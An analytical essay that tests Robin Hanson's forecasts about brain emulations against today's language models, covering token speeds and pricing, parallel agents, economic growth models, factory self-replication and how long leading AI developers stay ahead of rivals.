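These delays matter for Hanson's prediction that ems would crowd into a few dense cities. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*, a page from a company that passes developers' requests on to AI models, shows a delay of 1.1 seconds for Astra's paid fast mode. That is about ten times a person's reaction time and 11,000 times a kilo-em's. A signal can travel by fibre to the far side of the Earth and back in about 0.2 seconds, so customers lose little if their agents run on another continent. Developers can put data centres wherever power and land are cheap, and there is not yet any pressure to concentrate language-model agents in a few dense cities.

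### What speed costs

Developers now sell speed as a separate product, so their prices give a rough test of whether cost is proportional to speed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's newest model costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and its fast mode costs twice as much and is up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI also charges double for GPT-6 Astra's fast mode and half the standard price for slower processing, so a million tokens written by Astra cost $25, $50 or $100, depending on the speed.

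An agent that writes without stopping at 70 tokens a second produces about 250,000 tokens an hour, which cost about $10 at Fable 5.2's standard price. At 2.5 times the speed, it produces about 630,000 tokens an hour at twice the price per token, for about $50. Under Hanson's rule, the faster hour would cost $25.

Speed cost much more in February, when Anthropic charged six times the standard price for a fast mode with the same 2.5-fold gain, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported. An hour of fast writing then cost 15 times as much as an hour at standard speed, so the hourly price grew with about the cube of the speed. By November it was growing with a little less than the square. The drop in price may reflect thinner margins rather than lower costs. But if it continues at a similar pace, language models could come close to Hanson's rule over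 the range of speeds that developers sell.

Changing speed also costs money. Hanson's emulations change speed by moving to different hardware. When a programmer turns on fast mode partway through a conversation, Anthropic charges the full fast-mode price to reread the conversation so far, because the two modes store it separately. For a 500,000-token conversation with Fable 5.2, this costs $8.

Anthropic recommends fast mode when a person is waiting, for example during live debugging, and standard speed for long tasks the agent does alone. This fits Hanson's 1994 view that very fast hardware might not be worth its cost for the first emulations while most co-workers and processes still ran at human speed. He expected this to change once there were enough emulations to form communities that standardised on a faster speed. More speed might similarly become worth buying for agents that work mainly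 with other agents, and the agents with the most others waiting for them would probably get it first.

### Comparing tokens with thoughts

At three-quarters of a word per token, a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 4,500 words a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so the model is 30 times as fast. A kilo-em talking at its natural pace would produce 150,000 words a minute. A language model would need about 3,300 tokens a second to match it.

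| System | Tokens a second | Words a minute | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 39 to 71 | 1,800 to 3,200 | 12 to 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast mode | 84 | 3,800 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | up to 310 to 570 | 14,000 to 26,000 | 90 to 170 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips | up to 750 | 34,000 | 225 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | 45,000 | 300 |
| Gimlet's target | up to 3,000 | 135,000 | 900 |
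| A kilo-em talking | 3,300 | 150,000 | 1,000 |

By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips is almost as fast as the 7-millimetre emulation, which would speak at about 870 tokens a second. The speeds of the standard services fit Amodei's estimate that copies of a model could work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Speech is a poor measure of thought. While a person talks, the brain is also following the listener's face, planning the next point and rejecting ideas that never become words. A language model does some of its work inside the network, but on hard problems it also has to write out its reasoning as tokens. If GPT-6 Astra wrote 71 tokens a second for the full 214 seconds before its answer, it produced about 11,000 words of reasoning. A person would need more than an hour to say that much, but might reach the same conclusion after a few minutes of quiet thought, or might never reach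 it.

The speed advantage also depends on the activity. A writer who needs ten hours for a 3,000-word essay writes five words a minute. GPT-6 Astra can write one in about a minute, which makes it more than 600 times as fast as the writer but only 21 times as fast as a speaker. If it first spends 214 seconds on reasoning, it is only about 130 times as fast as the writer. A kilo-em would take 36 seconds to write the essay.

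Original text on demand, which Shulman's imagined project used to convince billionaires that it had fast emulations, would prove nothing of the kind now.

### Many agents at once

Serial speed is how quickly one mind gets through steps that depend on one another. Adding more minds does not change serial speed, but it can shorten a project whose parts can be done at the same time.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, shows how much a large number of agents can do by working at once. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, equal to one agent running continuously for about 100 years, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each.

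No single chain of reasoning in that run could have been nearly that long. At 70 tokens a second, an agent that never paused would write about 17 million words in 88 hours. A person talking without a break could say as many in about 1,850 hours, roughly a working year. The agents could pass results to one another, but a chain of steps passed between agents would still have had to fit into the 88 hours. In that time, ten kilo-ems would also have put in 880,000 hours, and each would have had ten years to think.

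A hard mathematical problem suits this approach because agents can try thousands of ideas at once and drop the ones that fail. The total of 100 agent-years is a poor guide to how long one agent would have taken, because much of it presumably went into dead ends and repeated work. The 88 hours also exclude earlier work on the problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

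The gain from numbers shrinks quickly if even a little of the work has to happen in order. Let q be the share of the work that agents can't divide, and n the number of agents. A standard formula in computing, Amdahl's law, gives the speed-up as

S = 1 / (q + (1 − q)/n)

If none of the work has to be done in order, 10,000 agents finish it 10,000 times faster than one agent. If q, the share that must be done in order, is 0.1%, they finish about 900 times faster, and if q is 1%, only 99 times faster. In the last case, adding another 90,000 agents raises the speed-up only from 99 to about 100, while doubling every agent's speed would double the speed-up.

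### Work that has to wait

Agents can't divide some steps, such as long arguments in which each line depends on the last. Faster chips help with those, but they don't help when an agent is waiting for something else, such as a test, an experiment, a slow website or a manager's approval.

Suppose a coding agent writes 2,000 tokens, runs a set of tests that takes a minute, reads the results and repeats this 20 times. At 70 tokens a second, it spends about 10 minutes writing and 20 minutes waiting. At 750 tokens a second, the writing takes less than a minute, but the job still takes 21 minutes. Generating tokens about 11 times as fast makes the agent only about 1.4 times as fast.

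A fast emulation would have the same problem, and would also experience the wait. A one-minute test would feel like 17 hours to a kilo-em. Hanson noted in 1994 that computers would seem slow to fast minds, which would therefore use them less. In the book, he expects programmers to run fast anyway and software to adapt by shifting towards programs that many processors can run at once. Testers can already save some time by splitting a large set of tests across many machines, but a biologist can't make cells grow faster this way.

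Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic professional work, at standard speed and on its own faster chips. On the faster chips, the model finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast, with no loss of quality. If it generated tokens ten times as fast, which is a guess based on the speeds of other leading models, about 9% of the original time went on things that faster chips couldn't speed up. Even instant token generation would then make the work only about 11 times as fast.

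Developers can also save time by making models work more efficiently. In a computer-use test with simulated delays, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

How much faster language models work than people depends heavily on the kind of work. When OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, it reported that leading models finished the tasks roughly 100 times as fast as human experts. On METR's tasks, agents are typically only several times as fast. Part of the difference may come from waiting, since an agent can write a report almost without stopping but must repeatedly wait for programs and tests to run when it works on software.

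Neither comparison includes the time a person spends checking the result. Suppose an expert takes seven hours to write a report and an agent takes about four minutes. If a manager then spends half an hour checking the agent's report, it is ready about 12 times faster than the expert's. Making the agent ten times faster would raise that speedup only to about 14, while skipping the check with the original agent would raise it to about 100. An employer in a hurry therefore has much more to gain by reducing the checking than by paying for a faster agent.

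## Predicted and actual economic growth

Hanson expects an economy of machine workers to grow quickly, though he attributes little of that growth to faster thinking. He has supported the forecast with a growth model in which output doubles about every 18 months. He has also used the pattern of past economic eras, which implies doubling every few weeks if it continues, and estimates of how quickly factories could build more factories, which range from weeks to months. At its present pace, the world economy takes more than 20 years to double.

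### A growth model with machine workers

Hanson started from an equation that economists often use to describe growth:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is the economy's yearly output, L is labour and M is ordinary computers. K is all other capital, such as factories, roads and education. A is the general level of technology, which sets how much output the economy gets from given inputs. The exponents measure how much output responds to each input. If α, the exponent on labour, is 0.25, then 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%.

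Hanson then splits labour into two parts, L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines that can do human jobs. Machine workers are computers, so they get cheaper as fast as computers do. Writing g for a growth rate, the equation implies

g_Y = g_A + α g_L + β g_K + γ g_M

Hanson assumes that investors keep buying capital as long as it earns a constant required rate of return. In steady growth, ordinary capital then grows as fast as output. The stock of computers grows faster, because the same money buys more of them every year. If output grows at rate g_Y and the price of computers falls at rate p, the stock of computers grows at g_Y + p.

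While machine workers cost too much to compete, labour grows only as fast as the population, at rate n. Substituting these rates and solving for g_Y gives

g_Y = (g_A + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Once machine workers are cheap enough, employers buy them as they buy other computers, so labour also grows at g_Y + p. The result is

g_Y = (g_A + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson chose cautious values, setting α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with the population growing 1.5% a year and general technology improving 1% a year. Computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 34.7%.

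| | Top of the formula | Bottom | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people do human jobs | 1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7 = 2.07 | 0.48 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 1 + 0.27 × 34.7 = 10.4 | 0.23 | 45% | 18 months |
| People keep a labour share of 0.05 | 1 + 0.05 × 1.5 + 0.22 × 34.7 = 8.7 | 0.28 | 31% | 27 months |

These are continuously compounded rates, so output growing at 45% would be 57% higher after a year. The number of machine workers would grow at 79.7% (45% plus 34.7%), doubling about every ten months. Wages would halve every two years along with the price of computers.

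Most of this speed comes from the falling price of computers. If computer prices stopped falling, the formula for an economy run by machines would give growth of 4.3% a year, which is no faster than before. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%, and each round of reinvestment yields less than the last. Raising the exponents by a fifth, while slowing general progress to keep today's growth rate the same, brings the doubling time below six months.

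The growth forecast therefore depends largely on how fast the price of machine labour falls. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) report in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, which would lengthen Hanson's doubling time for output from 18 months to about 23. But the cost of reaching a given score with a language model has fallen at least fivefold a year, because the software improves too. If all machine labour got cheaper that fast, output would double about every four months. However, robots have not got cheaper that fast, and much of the economy's work is physical.

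Hanson relied on the more cautious version of his model, but he also tried one in which technology improves as the economy gains experience. In that version, cutting the share of labour that only people can supply from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and cutting it to 0.24 makes growth accelerate without limit. Computers have probably taken over more than 4% of paid work since the late 1990s with no such effect, so this version looks wrong.

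### What later economists changed

In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek build on Hanson's paper. They conclude that growth would speed up dramatically under nearly any standard assumptions once machines can replace people in production, because machines could then help make more machines.

Their version includes an input that nobody can produce more of, such as land. If land has an exponent of 0.05 and machines supply everything else, steady growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05. Progress of 1% a year would then produce 20% annual growth, even if machines never got cheaper. Today, with capital at about a third of the economy, the same progress supports growth of about 1.5%. Hanson's model in effect gives such fixed inputs an exponent of 0.23, which is why it needs falling computer prices to grow quickly.

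Trammell and Korinek think 0.05 is reasonable because natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the ground. They also take up Hanson's point that full automation may eventually arrive without any breakthrough in cost. Suppose a machine that can do any job costs $200,000 a year to run, and an average worker earns $60,000. If wages grow 2% a year, the machine will cost less than the worker after about 61 years, even if nobody improves it.

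Erdil and Besiroglu worked out how cheap machine workers would have to be for the world economy to grow by more than 30% a year, which they call explosive growth. They leave out technological progress altogether. If s is the share of output that people save and c is the cost of a machine worker that does as much as the average American, the condition is

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a computer matching the brain's 10^15 operations a second would cost about $15,000 per worker, so a savings rate of 20% would be enough for explosive growth. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the cost is $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produced. Whether explosive growth is possible can therefore depend on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing speed. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century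 at about even.

### The pattern of past eras

Hanson estimates that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, and he expects a similar jump in the growth rate next.

The fullest version is Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000. He took 54 estimates of world output over two million years, mostly from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had derived the older ones from population estimates. He then looked for the combination of steady growth curves that fitted them best. If x is the output of an old way of life and y the output of a new one, he combined them as

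(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is simple addition. Larger values make the switch more abrupt, and values near 0 make it very slow. The best-fit value of a was 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with foragers for land, and 0.094 for the switch to industry, which helped farmers as well as replacing them.

| Era | Doubling time | When it became the larger part |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | before the data begin |
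| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The last row is strange, because the economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson argued that the world was still in a long transition and that growth would keep rising towards that pace. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article forecast a doubling time of a week to a month, which is shorter than a 60- to 250-fold speed-up from 15 years would give. This is probably because he started from 6.3 years, which gives about one to five and a half weeks.

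His dates seem to depend on the same assumption. In the article, he noted that animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, while the industrial economy had doubled ten times. If industry also lasts for 16 doublings, the next transition comes around 2075. To finish by then, the remaining six doublings would have to average 11 years each, compared with the 15 he gave for the present. Growth on the 1998 curve speeds up by just about enough for that. If output keeps doubling every 22 years, as it does at recent growth rates, the six doublings will last from 2008 until about 2140.

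Hanson's forecast also changed as he refined the method. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) forecast a shift within about fifty years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. His paper on machine intelligence cites a median projection of one to two years, starting around 2025. By May 2000 his estimate of the doubling time was 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and the possible dates for the shift included 1976 and 1996, both already past, and 2067, 2075 and 2120.

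Hanson tested the method by leaving out all data after 1900. His preferred version predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but it grew 37-fold. That version also put the industrial takeover in 2060 instead of 2020. A simpler version that added four growth curves together predicted 35-fold growth. Hanson concluded that his timing estimates were less reliable than his growth rate estimates.

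### Whether three eras are enough

The three eras give only two jumps, and the evidence for the first is very rough. The estimated chance of another jump also depends on how one counts. Two jumps in about 10,000 years suggest a chance of about 2% in any century. Hanson instead counts by doublings of the economy, and he lists about 26 doublings with two jumps among them. At today's pace, the economy will double four or five times in the next century, which puts the chance nearer 30%. He counts this way because he thinks a larger economy has more chances to discover a new way of growing. That is plausible, but two jumps are too few to confirm it.

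The pattern of steady exponential eras is also in dispute. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that productivity rises by about the same amount each year, not the same percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. The yearly gain jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found the same pattern with further tests, and showed that professional forecasts fit it too. These studies measure productivity instead of total output, and they don't rule out another jump. But if they are right, the industrial era has no constant doubling time for Hanson to divide by 60 or 250.

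In his 2016 review for Econlib, Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim." He argued that almost all fantastic claims are false, and that this is better evidence than a pattern of two past jumps in growth. He said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that the same reasoning would have ruled out farming and industry. He suspected that in 1850 Caplan would also have given manned flight very low odds. This is a good reply to a probability near zero, but it supports only the claim that some large jump is possible, and monthly doubling is much more specific. Doubling every two years would also be a large jump, to about ten times today's growth rate.

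### How quickly factories can build factories

Hanson's third argument is that factories could multiply quickly if the supply of human workers didn't limit them. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he put the doubling time of physical capital at a few weeks to a few months. He thought machine workers explained the next jump in growth better than intelligent machines improving their own intelligence.

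His book, in a passage Caplan quotes, describes a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If it could make the other half just as fast, it would copy itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of such designs, larger printers weighing 200 to 500 kilograms would need one to three months to produce their own weight. NASA's 1980s design for a 100-ton lunar factory would have taken about a year to copy itself. The time tends to rise with the fourth root of the mass, so a machine 10,000 times as heavy takes about ten times as long.

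Caplan objected that hundreds of bottlenecks, such as zoning laws and scarce natural resources, would slow growth. A printer also doesn't make the building around it, the power station or the mine that supplies its metal, and all of these must double for the economy to double.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving who posts as djbinder, includes all of these. Its calculation uses US government tables that show what each of 398 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it needs. It assumes that machines can do all human work and that no other technology improves, then finds the mix of industries that can reproduce itself fastest. The table gives the results for plants that run day and night except for normal maintenance.

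| What the calculation includes | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free workers | 85% | 10 months |
| Robots and computers at likely prices | 79% | 11 months |
| Mining and energy that need twice as much capital | 70% | 12 months |
| Delays in delivery and building | 59% | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 32% | 26 months |

Replacing the workers costs little in this calculation. A robot with a $30,000 body, working nearly all the time at $30 an hour, would pay for itself in about six weeks. Buildings and energy slow growth more. If a factory takes two years to finish, the capital tied up in it could have more than doubled elsewhere. An economy powered by solar panels and batteries would grow at about 45% a year before accounting for construction delays and consumption. One burning fossil fuels would grow faster, but quadrupling it would use up most of the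 world's oil.

A later part of the series helps to explain why Hanson's estimate was so much shorter. A machine shop can produce its own value in about 19 days, but solar power built by machines takes about 1.6 years to recover the energy and materials that went into it, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Because machine shops need electricity, an economy that relied on such panels could double no faster than about every 13 months, even if everything else were free.

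Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* similarly estimates that robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. It expects doubling in days or weeks only with very small machines that nobody has built yet. Hanson's monthly doubling would therefore require much better manufacturing as well as cheap workers.

Hanson's method may also point to a doubling time of about a year. In his 1998 paper, he suggested looking inside the old economy for something already growing at the new economy's pace. The number of scientific journals, for example, had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Trammell and Korinek report that the capacity of the world's stock of Nvidia AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If chip growth predicts the pace of the next economy as journal growth predicted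 that of the industrial economy, output should eventually double in somewhat less than a year. The comparison is loose, since many things grow quickly for a while and then stop.

### Why other economists expect much less

Many economists who study AI expect far slower growth than any of these calculations predict. The economist Charles Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but will add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate AI will make output 4% higher by 2040, which adds about a quarter of a percentage point to growth each year. They think a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

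Coey traces the disagreement to bottlenecks, the tasks that people still have to do and that hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti call these weak links. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, having machines do 90% of the work can raise output at most tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another, and estimate that output could then rise about 100-fold.

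A 100-fold rise could still be slow. It means growth of 58% a year if it takes ten years, but less than 10% a year if it takes fifty. So the pace of automation affects the speed of the gain more than bottlenecks affect its size. Jones and Tonetti expect automating the remaining tasks to take a very long time, while Hanson's model with machines in every job has no remaining tasks.

Economists may be underestimating the speed of growth, because machines improve at many tasks at once, as language models have, and firms have a strong incentive to reorganise production around the tasks machines do well. But because of bottlenecks, automating research alone might not be enough to sustain fast growth. Using the best estimate of how quickly new ideas get harder to find, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research while people still do the production would raise long-run growth only from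 a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Growth could be much faster temporarily as more computers are used for research.

Regulation is another possible bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu think it could delay automation but probably wouldn't stop it, because any country that allowed it would gain so much. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machines, but smugglers often got both out between the 1780s and the 1840s. Hanson similarly asked Caplan whether obstacles could last if removing them might let one city or nation quickly dominate the world. But a ban on building AI would be easier to enforce than one on carrying blueprints, at least while training requires huge data centres.

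### What the figures show so far

The median projection of a shift around 2025 has not come true. An economy that doubles every one to two years grows by 41 to 100% a year. The International Monetary Fund estimated world growth at 3.3% for 2024 and, in October 2025, forecast 3.2% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026. At that pace output doubles in about 22 years. A median projection leaves a 50% chance that the shift comes later, so the miss is only mild evidence against the method.

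The 1998 curve fails more clearly. In Hanson's formula, the growth rate in any year is a weighted average of the old and new eras' rates, with equal weights in 2020. That gives growth of about 5.7% a year in 2020, rising slowly after that, but the world economy has grown at little more than half that rate. The curve was supposed to show a transition already under way, yet output has been taking longer to double than the 15 years he started from.

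American figures give slightly more support to the view that AI will have a large effect. Early in 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its earlier average of 1.4%. Part of his evidence was a revision that cut recorded job growth by about 403,000. That is about 0.25% of all American jobs, so it can account for only about a quarter of a percentage point of that growth. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* lists as a myth the idea that AI caused the productivity boom.

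Productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, as businesses adopted computers and the internet. Another decade of such growth would fit Hanson's current guess that AI will matter about as much as the internet, but that rate is far below the 45% a year in his model.

AI revenue started small but has grown much faster than the economy. Morningstar estimates that American companies took in perhaps $100 billion from AI services in 2025, about 0.3% of the country's output. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* puts OpenAI's revenue growth that year at about 200 to 300%, and Anthropic's at around 800%. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was taking in $17 billion.

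If total AI revenue started at $100 billion and tripled every year, it would reach about $24 trillion by 2030, more than all the wages in the United States today. Growth at that pace would be a good sign that Hanson's model had begun to apply. But the same source cites data showing that when a fast-growing software company doubles its revenue, its growth rate tends to fall by a third to a half. If AI revenue began by tripling and its growth rate fell by a third with every doubling, it would reach only about $2 trillion by 2030. Some of that would replace spending on older software and services, so output would rise by less than $2 trillion.

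Investment is larger than revenue. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would together spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment that year, 77% more than in 2025. The increase of roughly $315 billion is about a quarter of a percent of world output, which is around $120 trillion. World growth of 10% in a year would add $12 trillion, about 40 times as much. Part of the increase in spending also reflects higher chip prices rather than extra output.

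### How growth could hide from the statistics

Hanson's critics have asked what it would mean for the economy to double every month. When a reader of the economist Arnold Kling's blog wondered how people could spend twice as much money after a month, Kling (2008) replied that it meant producing twice as much real stuff. Hanson told another critic that a subsistence economy mostly produces subsistence, so an economy of emulations would mostly produce the computers, energy, cooling and structures they need. Language models need the same things, but nobody counts their needs as consumption. If machines build data centres only to run more machines, output can grow very fast while people's lives barely change.

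Growth statistics today are more likely to understate what AI adds to output than to overstate it. If a legal document that used to cost $500 now costs $50, spending on documents falls unless customers buy at least ten times as many. Statisticians try to correct for this by measuring how prices change, but they can't easily tell whether the cheap document is as good as the old one. Work that an employee does with an AI model inside a firm appears in the figures only when it changes what the firm sells.

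Official figures also arrive late. Statisticians did not revise the 2025 job numbers until early 2026. That delay hardly matters when the economy takes decades to double, but an economy that doubled every month would have grown more than 4,000-fold before such a revision came out.

### What to look for by 2030

Hanson's growth forecast applies only once machines can do nearly every job for less than people cost, so growth figures have to be read alongside what machines can do. If robots and AI models can do almost all work cheaply by 2027, and the world economy is still growing at 3% in 2030, that would be strong evidence against his forecast. Even then, a few slow years would be understandable, because factories would need time to change what they produce. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that it would take several years for machinery to rise from 1.1% of American output to about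 17%, machinery's share in the fastest-growing economy.

If machines still can't do most physical work in 2030 and the economy is growing at 3 or 4%, that growth rate would be little evidence for or against the model. It would be further evidence against the 1998 growth curve, which predicts about 6% by then. It would also be consistent with Hanson's current view that language models won't replace most workers, which could be right even if he is wrong about when the next era begins.

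World growth above 10% in any single year would be strong evidence for his forecast, because the world economy has never grown that fast. The same growth in a single poor country would be much weaker evidence, because China grew that fast for years by adopting existing technology. Growth of 10% in the United States, outside a recovery from a slump, would be almost as persuasive as 10% growth worldwide.

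Two other figures, spending on information-processing equipment and interest rates, might rise before output does. By Trammell and Korinek's count, Americans spent less than 2% of their output on such equipment in 2024, and a move to machine workers should raise that share several-fold. Interest rates should also rise, because lenders would want a return as high as they could get by owning machines. Hanson wrote in the IEEE article that interest rates in such an economy would be about as high as its growth rate. Markets set interest rates every day, so a rise would be visible before official statistics came out. If long-term interest rates in 2030 are still a few percent above inflation, investors don't expect output to start doubling every year or two soon.

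Ordinary growth figures in 2030 would not rule out a jump soon afterwards. In his 1998 paper, Hanson illustrated a transition that people first notice in 2041, when the growth rate rises by only 6%, which would take growth of 3.2% to about 3.4%. Forecasters revise their estimates by more than that several times a year. Yet within six years of that rise, the economy in his example has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

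## How long a leading developer stays ahead

Hanson expected the first project that emulated a brain to lead its rivals by at most about a year, because information leaks from projects and there are probably few ways to emulate a brain. Language models are a reasonable test of his estimate, because several companies sell models built in much the same way and outside groups score them all on the same tasks.

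### The companies at the top

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 led it for 352 days after OpenAI released it in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Epoch AI found that no model has led for more than 98 days since then, and that the median lead up to June 2026 was about seven weeks. GPT-4's lead, the longest on record, was slightly shorter than Hanson's figure of one year.

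Companies lead for longer than individual models do, because the model that overtakes a leading model often comes from the same company. On the scores Epoch AI lists, four successive OpenAI models held first place from April to November 2025, about seven months in all. Rivals were less than seven months behind, though. xAI's Grok 4 matched o3, the first of the four, in less than three months, but OpenAI had released a better model by then.

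In November 2026 the two leading companies became tied. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. According to that month's *Epoch Brief*, it scored 174 on the index, compared with 169 for the previous best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead is roughly four months of progress. But eight days after the release, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) described GPT-6.2 Astra as sharing the top of the index.

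OpenAI can't have caught up by copying Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that learned a rival's methods on the day of release would have to train a new model, which might take three months. OpenAI's work must have been nearly finished when Fable 5.2 came out. This fits Hanson's guess about the small number of methods better than his argument about leaks. The leaders seem to stay close mainly because they spend heavily on similar approaches at the same time.

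### The companies behind them

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Four months looks too short, because Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

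Most other estimates are longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's scores imply nearly the same lag, since the model scored about the same at release as GPT-5 did in August 2025. In *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*, Epoch AI also estimated that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023.

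The measured lag between open models and the frontier depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure is probably closer to the truth. For hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026, and the UK's AI safety institute found 4 to 7 months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

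Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller than it does in months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models were 6% behind in June, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the figure at around 3% by October. On Epoch AI's index, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 in June, about 5% below the best American model, but an American model had passed that score seven months earlier. The index has no natural zero, so a percentage difference on it is a poor measure of how far behind a model is in time.

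A model can also catch up at one skill and stay behind at others. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) called the American lead "all but erased". However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models in hacking tests.

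All these lags are shorter than a year, so Hanson's estimate has held so far. But the same lag matters more when progress is faster. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recent figures suggest, a developer with a seven-month lead has agents that can finish tasks almost four times as long as its rivals' agents can.

### How followers catch up

Ideas spread when researchers talk, change employers or work out a rival's method from what it has made public. *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. Several companies released similar models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with about a tenth of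 the computation used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Just learning that an approach works saves a rival from spending money on others that don't.

A company can also send a rival's stronger model a great many questions and train its own model to give similar answers. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of R1's ability to another model, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Even at $40 per million tokens, the price of Fable 5.2's output, 100 billion tokens would cost $4 million, which is tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

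Training a model on another model's answers works less well when the new model is much smaller. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token, answered 71.5% of a set of very hard science questions correctly. Of the models trained on R1's answers, one that uses 32 billion parameters per token got 62.1%, and one that uses 1.5 billion got 33.8%.

In September 2026, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of buying bulk subscriptions to American models and training on the outputs. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that China's foreign ministry called this "groundless". She also quotes an analyst who credits the Chinese companies with more efficient ways of computing attention, the step that determines which parts of a text are relevant to each other.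 Training on American outputs and computing attention more efficiently could both have helped narrow the gap.

Stealing the file that contains a finished model would be the fastest way to catch up, because the thief could run the model the same day without training anything. The same would be true of a stolen emulation.

Copying narrows a gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. American companies read Chinese developers' papers and can examine their open models, so ideas flow both ways. If both sides gain equally, a company with ten times the computing power keeps its tenfold advantage. Training on a stronger model's outputs helps followers more, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

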